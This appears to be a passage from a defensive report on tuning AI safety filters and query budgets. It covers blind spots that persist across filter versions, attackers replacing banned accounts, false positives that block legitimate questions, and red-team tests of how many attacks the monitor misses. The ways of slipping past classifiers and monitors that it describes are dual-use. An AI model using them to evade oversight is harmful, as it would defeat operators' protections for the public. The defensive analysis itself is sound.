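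If harmful texts pass on the first try, a smaller budget won't help, since the attacker did not need repeated queries to find them. The operator should check whether the same texts passed earlier versions of the filter. If many did, the renewed filters have the same blind spots as the old ones, and renewing more often will not remove them.

If the time from each renewal to the first known successful attack falls from two months to two days over several versions, attackers are probably reusing what they learned earlier. The drop could also mean that more people are attacking or that the operator has become better at noticing successful attacks, so the number of queries per success is a more reliable measure when the operator can estimate it.

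According to The Hacker News, Anthropic found that when it banned one account in these networks, a new one took its place. If suspensions rise but the number of borderline queries stays the same, attackers are probably replacing accounts as fast as the operator closes them.

Honest users may notice a problem first. More successful appeals, or more complaints that previously allowed questions no longer work, suggest that the limits are too strict or that a new version has a higher false-positive rate. If operators then loosen the rules, as Anthropic did with its biology blocks, they change the filter's threshold and have to test the budget again.

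A lack of alerts proves little unless the operator knows how many attacks its monitor misses. The operator can find out by running a test campaign without telling the people who watch the monitor. Suppose testers send 50,000 queries from 50 accounts and the monitor links only 5,000 of them to the same campaign. The monitor has undercounted by a factor of ten, so a real attacker who appeared to have used a tenth of the query budget might already have used all of it.
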